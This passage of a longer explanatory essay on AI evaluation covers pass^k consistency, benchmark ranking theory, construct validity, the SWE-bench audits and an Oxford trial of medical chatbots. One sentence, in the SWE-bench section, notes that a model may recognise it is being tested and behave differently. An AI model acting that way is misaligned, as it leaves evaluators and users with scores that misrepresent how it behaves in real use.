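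The comparison with humans is weaker because the human teams chose what to submit, while Perrett and colleagues kept everything the model wrote. They also tested only one model on one task, and newer models have replaced it. Their results are good evidence that evaluations should measure the size of errors, but they don't show how often today's models fail this badly.

Severe errors often occur in small subsets of the data. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a US emergency call centre that had begun to offer machine translation for text messages to 911 in 55 languages. Two colleagues of Downing, a social worker who supports refugees and immigrants, tried it in Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The system handled only Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local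 Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The vendor had given the centre's staff no evaluation data.

Court and colleagues argue that people without long experience of translation metrics may take a high score as proof that "mission-critical errors have already been eliminated". That would be a mistake, because an average can hide failures in a small group of calls. In 2024, about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls used an interpreter, so failing every one of those callers would have lowered its overall success rate by only 0.6 percentage points. The paper is a case study based on a few visits and does not measure how often the translations go wrong, but it is right to recommend that vendors publish the accuracy for each language under conditions like those of a real emergency, with human assessments as well as automatic scores.

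### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators use two measures of how a model does when it tries the same task several times. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, while pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed.

A model that succeeds at a task 75 percent of the time has about a 42 percent chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row, and about a 98 percent chance (1 − 0.25³) of succeeding at least once in three tries. The same model can therefore look excellent or poor, depending on the measure.

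Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k for applications that have to behave consistently. Programming can be the first kind, because a developer can run unit tests on ten proposed solutions and keep one that passes. A refund assistant has to behave consistently because its mistakes aren't filtered out this way, and a correct second attempt doesn't recover money already sent to the wrong person.

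Cubing the average score gives pass^3 for a whole benchmark only if every task is equally hard for the model. The three models below all average 75 percent.

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 50% on the other half | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| 100% on three quarters of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 75% | 75% | 75% |

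The second model always passes the easy half three times in a row, and passes each task in the hard half three times in a row with a probability of 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. Its pass^3 is the average of 100 and 12.5, or about 56 percent, which is well above 42. Cubing the average score gives the lowest possible pass^3 for that average, so it understates the consistency of any model with uneven results. The third model is completely consistent, and a company that knew which tasks it failed could give those to people.

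The difference is large in practice. When Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024, GPT-4o passed about 61 percent of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single attempt. Raising 0.61 to the eighth power gives about 2 percent, but the measured pass^8 was about 25 percent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports a pass@10 of about 78 percent and a pass^10 of about 36 percent for a GPT-5 agent that operates a computer. The agent therefore always succeeded on about 36 percent of the tasks, never on 22 percent and sometimes on 42 percent. Its developers would look for a missing skill in the tasks it never completed and a source of randomness in those it sometimes completed.

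Evaluators should therefore calculate the measure for each task from its repeated runs and only then average. If a task succeeds c times in n runs, Yao and colleagues estimate the two measures by counting the possible selections of k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of them contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. Cubing the observed rate of 0.8 would give 0.51. Shortcuts of this kind are biased even for a single task. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that the corresponding shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

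Cubing the average gives the probability that the assistant will handle three different customers in a row without a failure, if their requests arrive at random from the live mix. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For ten random requests from the live mix, this probability is 0.900¹⁰, or 35 percent, for assistant B and 0.824¹⁰, or 14 percent, for A.

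Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more consistent. They ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each task, using tasks from τ-bench and from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their consistency measure is 1 for a task that a model always passes or always fails and 0 for one it passes half the time. A model that failed every task would also score 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy. They used only 26 tasks from τ-bench because they excluded those with known errors.

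Consistency can vary between slices as well. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, sorts its tasks into "go", "divert" and "stop" groups. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra had the same pass@3 and pass^3, so it never passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on the "stop" tasks than on the "go" tasks, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the "go" tasks. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of the 13 agents did not pass a single task on all three attempts.

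### Tasks as voters

Most large benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking of models. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores across tasks. Others use only the order of the models on each task and rank them by win rate, which is how often a model beats the others.

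Adding a model to a comparison can change how the others rank by win rate, even if every task still puts those others in the same order. Suppose nine tasks rank three models. Four tasks put them in the order P, Q, R, three in the order Q, R, P and two in the order R, P, Q. If each task compares every pair of models, P and Q have ten wins each and R has seven. A fourth model, S, then comes third on the first four tasks, second on the next three and last on the final two. Q now has 19 wins and P has 16, so they are no longer tied. (The paper gives P 17, a slip that doesn't affect the order.)

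Choosing the better model in each pair by majority of tasks doesn't solve the problem. P beats Q on six of the nine tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five, so each model loses to one of the others and there is no consistent overall ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can meet four conditions at once when voters may rank three or more candidates in any order. The rule would have to always produce a coherent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, prevent any one voter from dictating the result, and order any two candidates based only on how the voters rank those two.

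Averaging the scores avoids this problem, since adding a new model doesn't change the other models' averages. But tasks on which scores vary widely then affect the ranking more than tasks on which all models score about the same. To measure this effect, Zhang and Hardt calculated what would happen if random answers replaced part of a task's answer key, which shrinks the differences between models on that task but keeps their order. They searched for the pattern of noise that changed the overall ranking most, and compared the result with the benchmark's diversity, which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and 1 if the rankings have nothing in common.

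More diverse benchmarks had less stable rankings. Among benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between diversity and instability was 0.96. SuperGLUE, a set of similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the noise could move a model by up to 33 percent of the length of the ranking. For the more varied OpenLLM, the figures were 0.82 and 86 percent. A benchmark that repeated one task a hundred times would be perfectly stable but would measure only that task.

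These are worst cases. The search could randomise up to 99 percent of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task, so the experiment mostly measures how much a ranking depends on the weights of its tasks. Even when at least half of each task's answers had to stay intact, a model on OpenLLM could move by 45 percent of the ranking.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that real benchmarks rarely contain every possible combination of rankings. They treat metrics such as accuracy and speed as the voters. Suppose the models can be lined up, for instance from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks one position highest and models lower the further they are from it. Majority voting then gives a coherent ranking, and adding a model does not reverse the order of two others. The rankings had this structure in all 57 MMLU subjects for 1,426 of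 the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics examined (41 percent), so evaluators should check for it before relying on it. Even a coherent ranking may be wrong for a buyer who cares much more about accuracy than speed.

### When a decision needs one number

The shop can install only one assistant, so it has to weigh routine requests against disputed ones. If it doesn't calculate an average, a manager will do the weighing in her head, where nobody can check it. A single number with published weights is better, as long as the weights reflect how much each type of request matters to the decision rather than how often it appears in the test.

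The shop should publish the score and number of cases for each slice next to the average, along with the weights and where they came from. It should also say how much the weights could change without changing the decision. If partial refunds stay at 15 percent of requests, B overtakes A once disputed identities exceed 5.2 percent. The original test had 5 percent, just below that, which is why the averages were so close. Anyone who ranks more than two models should also publish the list of models and the rule that produced the ranking.

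Severe errors need a separate count. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent. The shop should report how many of B's eight failures on disputed identities sent money to the wrong person and how many only kept a genuine customer waiting. It should also run each disputed case several times and publish pass^k for those cases, because a thief who fails once can try again.

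## Does a benchmark measure the ability it names?

Slices and weights help only if each test case measures what it is supposed to. The online shop can check this for refunds, because it knows what a correct refund looks like. Checking is harder for an ability such as "medical reasoning", which nobody can observe directly and which a doctor, a patient and an insurer might define differently. A model could score 95 percent on a benchmark of medical reasoning mostly by recalling facts.

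### From a concept to a score

Social scientists have had this problem for decades with concepts such as ideology and democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI should borrow methods from social science. They divide measurement into four levels, which the table below applies to medical reasoning.

| Level | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
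| Background concept: everything people mean by the term | Making a diagnosis, choosing tests, weighing risks, judging urgency | People use one word for different abilities |
| Systematised concept: an explicit definition | "Choosing the most likely diagnosis for a written case" | The definition leaves out questioning the patient and judging urgency |
| Instruments: the items, the grading rule and the way of averaging | 500 exam questions with five options each, graded by exact match | A model can eliminate options by their wording, or remember the question from training |
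| Measurements: the resulting scores | 87 percent | A hospital reads a score on one country's exam questions as a forecast for its own patients |

If a benchmark's definition of medical ability leaves out questioning the patient, the benchmark will measure the wrong ability, even if its items and grading are flawless. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to write down how they define the ability before they build the benchmark. Doctors and patients can then object to the definition without reading any code.

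The researchers also list seven kinds of evidence for validity. The weakest is face validity, which means the test looks reasonable. Content validity means the items cover all the important parts of the concept. Predictive validity means the scores forecast later performance. (A later section compares medical exam scores with what happens when patients use the same models.) Convergent validity requires scores to agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity requires them to agree less with tests of different abilities. For example, a medical reasoning test that ranks models exactly as a spelling test does is probably not measuring medical reasoning.

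All this evidence applies to a particular use of the test. Wallach and colleagues insist that evaluators check validity again whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

### What 445 articles report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often researchers take these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, and a keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each article, an expert answered a list of questions about the definition, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

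Most articles (78.2 percent) defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Exact match was by far the most common scoring method, and 81.3 percent used it for at least some items. Only 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

Many benchmark authors also used whatever items were easy to get, which can bias a score in ways that are hard to notice. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high score on them doesn't predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

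The percentages are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review measures what authors wrote about their benchmarks, and a benchmark can work well even if nobody has argued for it. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks:

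1. Define the ability, state what the definition excludes and measure its components separately.
2. Measure nothing else. If the answer has to be in a strict format, test separately whether the model can produce that format.
3. Choose items that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. If the data come from an older benchmark, explain its limitations and compare the results.
5. Check whether models have seen the items in training, and keep some items secret.
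6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty of each score.
7. Study the errors to find out whether the model lacked the ability or failed for some other reason.
8. Explain why the tasks and the scoring support the claim.

Bean and colleagues try the list out on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its creators wrote new questions, described them clearly and reported results over several runs. But they attributed the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning without measuring the two separately, and they did not analyse the errors. Models later did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that treating it as a test of "logical reasoning" needs more explanation.

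### Attempts to measure validity

Kearns (2025), who co-wrote the review, has tried to settle such questions with statistics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyses the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and recognising shapes from drawing code. Psychologists use factor analysis on human test scores to look for a few hidden variables that explain why people who do well on some tests also do well on others. Earlier researchers who applied it to language models found one dominant factor, which could be taken for general intelligence but correlated strongly with the model's number of parameters.

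A survey of schoolchildren aged six to sixteen would have the same problem. Shoe size and vocabulary would rise together, and a factor analysis would find one strong factor behind both, which would simply be age. Kearns avoids this by putting size into the calculation:

ability = effect of size × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = weight of the ability in the task × ability + error specific to the task

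When there are several abilities, the second line adds up their contributions. Kearns also corrects for guessing, since a model that guesses gets 50 percent on the sarcasm task, which has two options, but 9 percent on the shapes task, which has eleven.

This approach fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the calculation more accurately than a rival method based on size. That is useful progress, but someone still has to look at the tasks and decide whether a remaining factor should be called "reasoning". The predictions were for other multiple-choice tasks in the same collection, so they are not evidence of predictive validity for real use.

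*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents BenchRisk, a system for rating benchmarks. It lists 57 ways in which a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, along with 196 precautions. The risk of each failure is its severity multiplied by its likelihood, which starts at 1. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8, so the risk starts at 0.8. If the benchmark's operators restrict the runs, the likelihood drops to 0.3 and the risk to 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points for the reduction. BenchRisk converts the points to a scale from 0 to 100 for each of five qualities.

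McGregor and colleagues scored 26 benchmarks. AILuminate, a safety test that shares an author with BenchRisk, had the highest average, at 74. MMLU got 40 and GSM8K got 31. The most common weakness was longevity. Twenty benchmarks scored 11 or less on it, mainly because academic researchers publish their questions so that others can repeat the test. Sixteen had no precaution against defining the task too broadly for the benchmark to cover.

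Bean and colleagues asked whether GSM8K measures grade-school mathematics, while BenchRisk estimates how easily its results could mislead a buyer, so GSM8K's low BenchRisk score does not contradict their favourable verdict. But the BenchRisk numbers are rough. Experts estimated the severities, and the raters gave credit for precautions described in public documents but did not test whether the benchmark's scores were right. When five raters scored the same benchmark separately, their agreement was only moderate. A gap as small as the one between 43 and 40 is therefore probably not meaningful, though the one between 74 and 40 probably is.

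### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

People have to examine a benchmark's items one by one to find out whether its scores are right. OpenAI has twice paid for this kind of review on versions of SWE-bench, whose name implies that it measures software engineering.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses problem reports that developers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the problem. A program grades the change with unit tests that the model never sees, including tests that failed before the developers' fix and tests that already passed.

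The original developer wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to judge every other solution that might work. OpenAI knew this caused errors, so in 2024 it had engineers review 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent).

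That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that the model often failed. But the 82 tasks are still 16.4 percent of all 500. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. Progress had slowed to six points in six months, perhaps partly because few passable tasks were left.

In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that were not in the report. In one task, a diagram tool had to be changed to read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features beyond those in the report. One report described a single missing result in a mathematical function, but the tests also covered two other problems that the developer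 had fixed at the same time.

The second reason for the withdrawal was contamination, meaning that a model was trained on test items or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the report did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the Django web framework had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question models from three companies about the tasks. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the report and the fix word for word. OpenAI concluded that all the models had been trained on at least some of the tasks. These examples prove exposure, but not how many points the exposure added to any model's score.

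OpenAI's own models compete on this benchmark, so it helps that an outside group agrees. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, drawing on the group's own review, labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI has since started a wider programme of benchmark audits, announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October (Stewart, 2026).

### The replacement had the same problem

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a data company, had released it as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months.

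OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and found 249 broken, or 34.1 percent of the benchmark. Nobody looked as closely at the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

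The faults in the two benchmarks push scores in different directions.

| Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| The tests require details that the task does not mention | Down, because correct solutions fail |
| The tests check features that the task does not ask for | Down, because complete solutions fail |
| The task description points to the wrong behaviour | Down, because a model that follows it fails |
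| The tests check too little of the requested feature | Up, because incomplete solutions pass |
| The model saw the task or its solution in training | Up, because it can recall the answer |

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. A score of 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro is about 587 passes. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were not broken, so at least 105 of the passes came from broken tasks. Weak tests probably explain some of these passes, since the engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in about 69 tasks, or 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Recalled solutions and lucky guesses may explain others.

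The faults can also combine. A model that remembers the original fix knows the function name that an overly strict test demands, while a better programmer that has never seen the fix fails. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed for this reason. A strict test can therefore raise a contaminated model above a more able one. (Even a good test checks only what the code does, and a later section covers whether a project's maintainers would accept the solutions that pass.)

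A model may also recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the items before. If it behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score will be a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

### How much work do benchmarks cover?

SWE-bench covers one part of one profession. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks to find out how much other work benchmarks cover. An LLM judge matched each benchmark prompt to the tasks it resembled, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

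By this measure, the benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5 percent of the total, in 208 occupations. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90 percent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. The benchmarks cover at least one task in 29 of the 36 computing and mathematical occupations, but in only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. They cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any that legal secretaries or court clerks do.

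Mercor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells evaluations and could sell new ones to fill the gaps on the map. Its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company had raised $750 million to expand businesses that include AI evaluation.

Mercor's selection rules also make coverage look lower than it is, as the company partly acknowledges. Its list of benchmarks is incomplete, and the number for each group of occupations is capped. The list leaves out benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and those that ask a model for answers or advice rather than completed work, so a test of medical advice would not count towards healthcare. The 90 percent also includes physical work, which a language-model benchmark could hardly cover. The figure is therefore not the share of work that AI cannot do, or even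 the share that nobody has tested.

The finding of uneven coverage is easier to believe than the exact total. *AI Agents for Human Work*, an academic project that maps agent benchmarks to jobs, also found that these benchmarks concentrate on programming, although 92.4 percent of employment is elsewhere.

A benchmark can also test tasks from a job without testing the whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks built from professional work outside programming. They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even high scores would not imply that AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. An accountant, for example, might first have to notice that a client has forgotten to send half of the receipts.

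### The case for rankings

Moritz Hardt accepts most of these criticisms and still defends benchmarks. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the standard complaints, including that results often fail to transfer to the real world, and writes, "All of this is true." He argues that model rankings often replicate even when absolute scores don't. Besides the ImageNot experiment described earlier, he points to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories. Popular models rank in largely the same order on it as on ImageNet, a much bigger and more varied benchmark. If the order holds across such different benchmarks, a researcher can use a flawed test to find the better of two designs.

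Rankings of language models agree less well. Hardt's explanation is that some models have had more practice for a particular test than others, like a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) tested a remedy, which is to give every model practice. For each of 24 benchmarks, they trained a copy of each of 61 open-weight models on practice data for that benchmark before testing it, producing 1,464 trained models.

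They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that looks at the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Without the extra training, the average τ between two benchmarks was 0.51. Ignoring ties, this means they ranked about 76 percent of model pairs in the same order. With the training, the average τ rose to 0.74, or 87 percent of model pairs. Agreement improved for 95 percent of the benchmark pairs. Among the mathematics benchmarks, τ rose from 0.56 to 0.82. So a good part of the disagreement between benchmarks came from unequal preparation of the models.

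This is strong evidence that the benchmarks measure something real, but weaker evidence that each one measures the ability in its name. After the extra training, common-sense benchmarks agreed slightly more with question-answering benchmarks (0.80) than with one another (0.75), whereas discriminant validity requires the opposite. A single factor accounted for 85 percent of the variation in all the scores, and it closely followed the amount of computation used to train each model. The rankings may agree so well because all the benchmarks mostly measure how big and how thoroughly trained a model is, much as Kearns found for the dominant factor in BIG-Bench Hard.

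All 61 models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the best current models. The nearest comparison is Mercor's extended version of GDPval, one of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed. Of the top five models on Mercor's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public version (78.6 percent) and the highest on the extended version (65.3 percent). Grok 4.6 fell from first place to third. For these five models τ is −0.2, which means that more pairs of models change order between the two versions than keep it. Contamination of the public version might explain this, but the new items may also be harder or test something slightly different. Five models from the top of one list are also a poor sample, because their scores are close together. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that rankings are stable among the best models.

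The argument from rankings justifies using benchmarks to draw up a shortlist of models for the shop's refund assistant. A model that does well on many benchmarks is likely to be better at new tasks than one that does badly on all of them. The argument helps less in choosing between two models of similar size and quality, because they hardly differ on the common factor.

Train-before-test also serves a different purpose from the shop's evaluation. In the version of their paper published at a machine-learning conference, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) say it compares models' "potential" instead of their performance as delivered. That suits a company that plans to train a model further on its own data. The shop wants to install a model as it is, so it should favour a candidate that has already had a lot of practice with customer service.

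The shop couldn't learn a model's error rate, the number it needs most, from even a perfectly reliable ranking. The best of ten models might send one refund in a thousand to the wrong person, or one in twenty, and it would rank first either way.

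## Do high test scores carry over to people using the system?

Medicine has the most direct research on whether a model's test scores predict how well people do when they use it. Researchers there can give a model a written case and then see how people do on the same case with the model's help.

### The Oxford trial

The main study on this question is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Andrew Bean of the Oxford Internet Institute led both this trial and the review of 445 benchmark articles.

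Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about health problems that could arise at home. They revised each one until they all agreed which of five options was right: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors' list for this case includes subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and meningitis.

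Participants imagined that they were the patient. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as often as they liked. A control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each participant did up to two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group. In each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

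Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
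| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in less than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right course of action in an average of 56.3 percent of cases, compared with less than 44.2 percent for people using them.

Neither result was better than the control group's. All four groups did about equally well at choosing what to do, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The control group was significantly better at naming conditions, with 1.76 times higher odds of a correct answer. (Odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. If 33 percent of the model users' answers were right, these odds would put the control group at about 46 percent.)

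The gap in naming conditions may look larger than it is because wrong guesses were not penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had an advantage. This doesn't apply to the course of action, where everyone had to choose one option. The gap there was smaller, and for Llama 3 it was small enough to be due to chance.

### Where the information was lost

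The models named a relevant condition more than 90 percent of the time when they could read the whole scenario, but only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations contained one. Many participants who did see a relevant condition then left it out of their answer. A short formula separates the two losses:

participant's success = m × k + (1 − m) × s

Here m is the share of conversations in which a relevant condition comes up, k is the share of those in which the participant includes it in the answer, and s is how often participants name a relevant condition that never came up. Averaged over the three models, m was about 0.69. If success was at most 0.345, then k was at most 0.50, even if s was zero, so participants left out at least half of the relevant suggestions. A model that mentioned a relevant condition every time would have raised their success to only about 50 percent,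 unless it also presented its suggestions in a way that people could use.

Participants had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their answers, 38.7 percent were correct, hardly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

The researchers then read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the margin of error on the share of incomplete first messages is about 18 percentage points, but the problem was clearly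 common.

The models made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. Another focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. In one conversation, the model recommended both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed errors and recovered from them. For example, Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, but the participant guided it back to the right conclusion.

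In two of the transcripts, people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in very similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other, correctly, to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues point out that only the person sent to emergency care had written that the headache came on suddenly.

The pair is a poor example of sensitivity to mere wording, because a sudden onset is an important sign of a haemorrhage and a doctor would have asked about it. A severe headache with a stiff neck could also mean meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail. A benchmark that always states the onset in the question would never reveal this failure.

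### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict it

Bean and colleagues next checked whether simpler tests would have predicted the results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models mostly scored above 60 percent, roughly the pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored more than 80 percent on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered the matching scenario correctly. Across models and scenarios, the MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results.

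The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Only six of the questions were about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. With six questions and a score of 80 percent, the sampling margin is about 32 points, which would hide all but a strong relationship. The trial shows that people can do badly with a model that passes the exam, but exam scores may still help predict where people will struggle.

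Simulated patients did much better than the humans, though testing with them seems closer to real use. The researchers told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult each of the three models about a scenario, ten times for each combination of model and scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of the conversations and chose the right course of action in 57.3 percent.

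The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, they chose the right course of action either every time or never. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to see whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios in the simulation corresponded to a ten-point difference among people. The slopes ranged from 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing the course of action and from −0.17 to −0.01 for naming conditions, where the trial detected no relationship.

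A likely reason is that a simulated patient behaves like the model it is talking to. It describes its symptoms in complete sentences, reads the whole reply, and doesn't get tired or assume from the start that the cause is stress.

Evaluators still rely on simulated patients, as *PatientAgentBench* did. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) tests nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with simulated patients who hold mistaken beliefs about their illness. One open-weight model plays every patient, so that differences in the results come from the models being tested. This helps compare models under equal conditions, but given the Oxford results, the scores may not predict how well the models would do with real patients.

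### What the trial cannot settle

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three that they tested. The participants, who earned £2.25, were also acting out symptoms they didn't have. A real patient can answer a question that the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether pressing on the stomach makes the pain worse, but may also be frightened or in too much pain to read a long reply. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

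The scenarios were fixed and mostly covered common conditions that a person could look up on a health service website. Models might help more with rare diseases, where a search is less likely to succeed.

The trial also used its own chat interface, connected directly to the models. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) explains that the same OpenAI model can come with different instructions, tools and safeguards in ChatGPT, in ChatGPT Health and through a direct connection. These are different applications in the sense used here, and people might do better with one than another.

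Bean and colleagues at Oxford make stronger claims in their public summary than in their paper. They write that "chatbots still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions with the models of 2024, but not for deciding what to do, where the groups did not differ significantly.

An earlier German trial makes it less likely that the result was peculiar to the Oxford study's design. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people judged whether a case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. Participants answered once, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a specialised symptom checker, and answered again. The cases came from descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care.

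The researchers had already given ChatGPT the full description, so participants could not leave anything out. Accuracy still did not improve. It was 54.8 percent before the advice and 54.2 percent after. With Ada, it rose from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. In separate interviews with 24 people who had used one of the two systems themselves, some found the amount of information overwhelming.

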